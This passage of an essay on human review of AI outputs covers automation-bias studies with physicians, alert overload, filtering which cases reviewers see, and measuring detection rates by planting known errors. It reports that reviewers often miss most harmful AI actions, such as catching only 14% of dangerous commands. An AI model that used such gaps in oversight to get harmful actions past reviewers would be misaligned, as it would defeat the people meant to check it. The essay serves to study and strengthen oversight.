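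There is better evidence that small changes can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which was seriously wrong in three of them. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is, plus a traffic light for each case based on three other AI models' ratings of its answer's accuracy. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Some of the improvement may have come from the other models' ratings, which showed the doctors which answers might be wrong. In a hospital, the traffic light would help only to the extent that those models were right, and doctors might start relying on it instead.

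The best argument for this position is that people can contribute things an automatic check can't. A programmer may know what the customer meant by a vague requirement, and Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks. The position's weakness is its condition that the job be well designed, because a defender can blame the design whenever reviewers miss something. No failure can count against the position unless its defender says beforehand what a good design is and how many errors it should catch.

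### Asking people to review less

Reviewers with limited attention may catch more errors by looking at fewer things. According to a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, cited in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them and say that 83% are false. Someone with that many alerts can't review them all properly and will ignore some whatever her instructions are, so it would be better to choose deliberately which ones she ignores.

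Suppose that reviewers who see every case catch a share $d_a$ of the harmful ones. An automatic filter could instead send them only some cases, including a share $s$ of all the harmful ones, of which they catch $d_f$. The filter improves matters if

$$s\,d_f > d_a$$

If a filter passes on 80% of the harmful cases, reviewers who caught 14% of harmful cases when they saw everything need to catch 17.5% of the ones they now see to match their earlier total. Reviewers who already caught 80% would need to catch every one. Reviewing less therefore makes most sense where reviewers are overwhelmed and miss most harmful cases, and it could do harm where they already catch most of them.

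Conklin and colleagues would also adjust the filter to how busy the reviewer is. Their example is a submarine technician who has other duties besides watching for cyberattacks. The system would use the boat's records of its depth, nearby vessels and manoeuvres to estimate how much attention the technician can spare, and would hold back low-value alerts in busy periods. They call this a hypothesis, and they haven't tested whether such records predict how well anyone reviews. They recognise that a person who sees less may come to approve whatever is left. To counter this, they would record everything the system handled alone and make people review a sample of ordinary cases from time to time.

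People also may not treat a case neutrally when a system passes it to them without advice. In the respiratory-failure study, the AI system withheld its advice in some cases. Clinicians' accuracy in those cases was 55%, higher than with bad advice but lower than the 62% they achieved alone (these estimates are imprecise). They also more often failed to treat patients who needed it, perhaps because they took the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong. This effect appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice before.

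### Counting only what reviewers are known to catch

A company that assumes its reviewers stop 90% of harmful actions expects 100 of every 1,000 to get through. If the reviewers stop only 14%, 860 get through. The company may release a system, or give up some other protection, because it is relying on reviewers who miss most harmful actions. This is the main reason not to count human review as a safeguard until someone has measured how much it stops.

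The easier alternatives to measuring how many errors reviewers catch don't work well. In the coding study, reviewers were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they caught one. Activity logs would have shown extra checking in 92% of the tasks, although participants fixed only 39% of the defects. Approval rates don't show whether reviewers are catching errors. Results from elsewhere don't help much either, because even with similar reviewers, detection rates across six defects ranged from 8% to 75%.

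An organisation can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the work, as Anthropic did with its testers. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If reviewers catch half of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%, and narrowing that to five points either way takes nearly 400. The measured rate is also likely to be higher than the rate for rare or unfamiliar failures, because planting errors makes them more common, which may put reviewers on their guard, and because planted errors resemble mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

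A reviewer who catches 14% of dangerous commands is still better than no reviewer, if the review takes few resources and nothing else changes. That is a reason to keep the reviewer, but it does not justify assuming that she catches more than she does. Overseers also judge whether decisions are fair, and this work has no detection rate because there is no agreed right answer. An organisation can still measure how well they do the parts of the job that have right answers.

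Tests of human reviewers should match the conditions in which they actually work. Kelley's soldiers got worse within half an hour of starting a quiet watch. A test of fresh reviewers would miss a decline like that, as would nearly all the studies of AI review described here.
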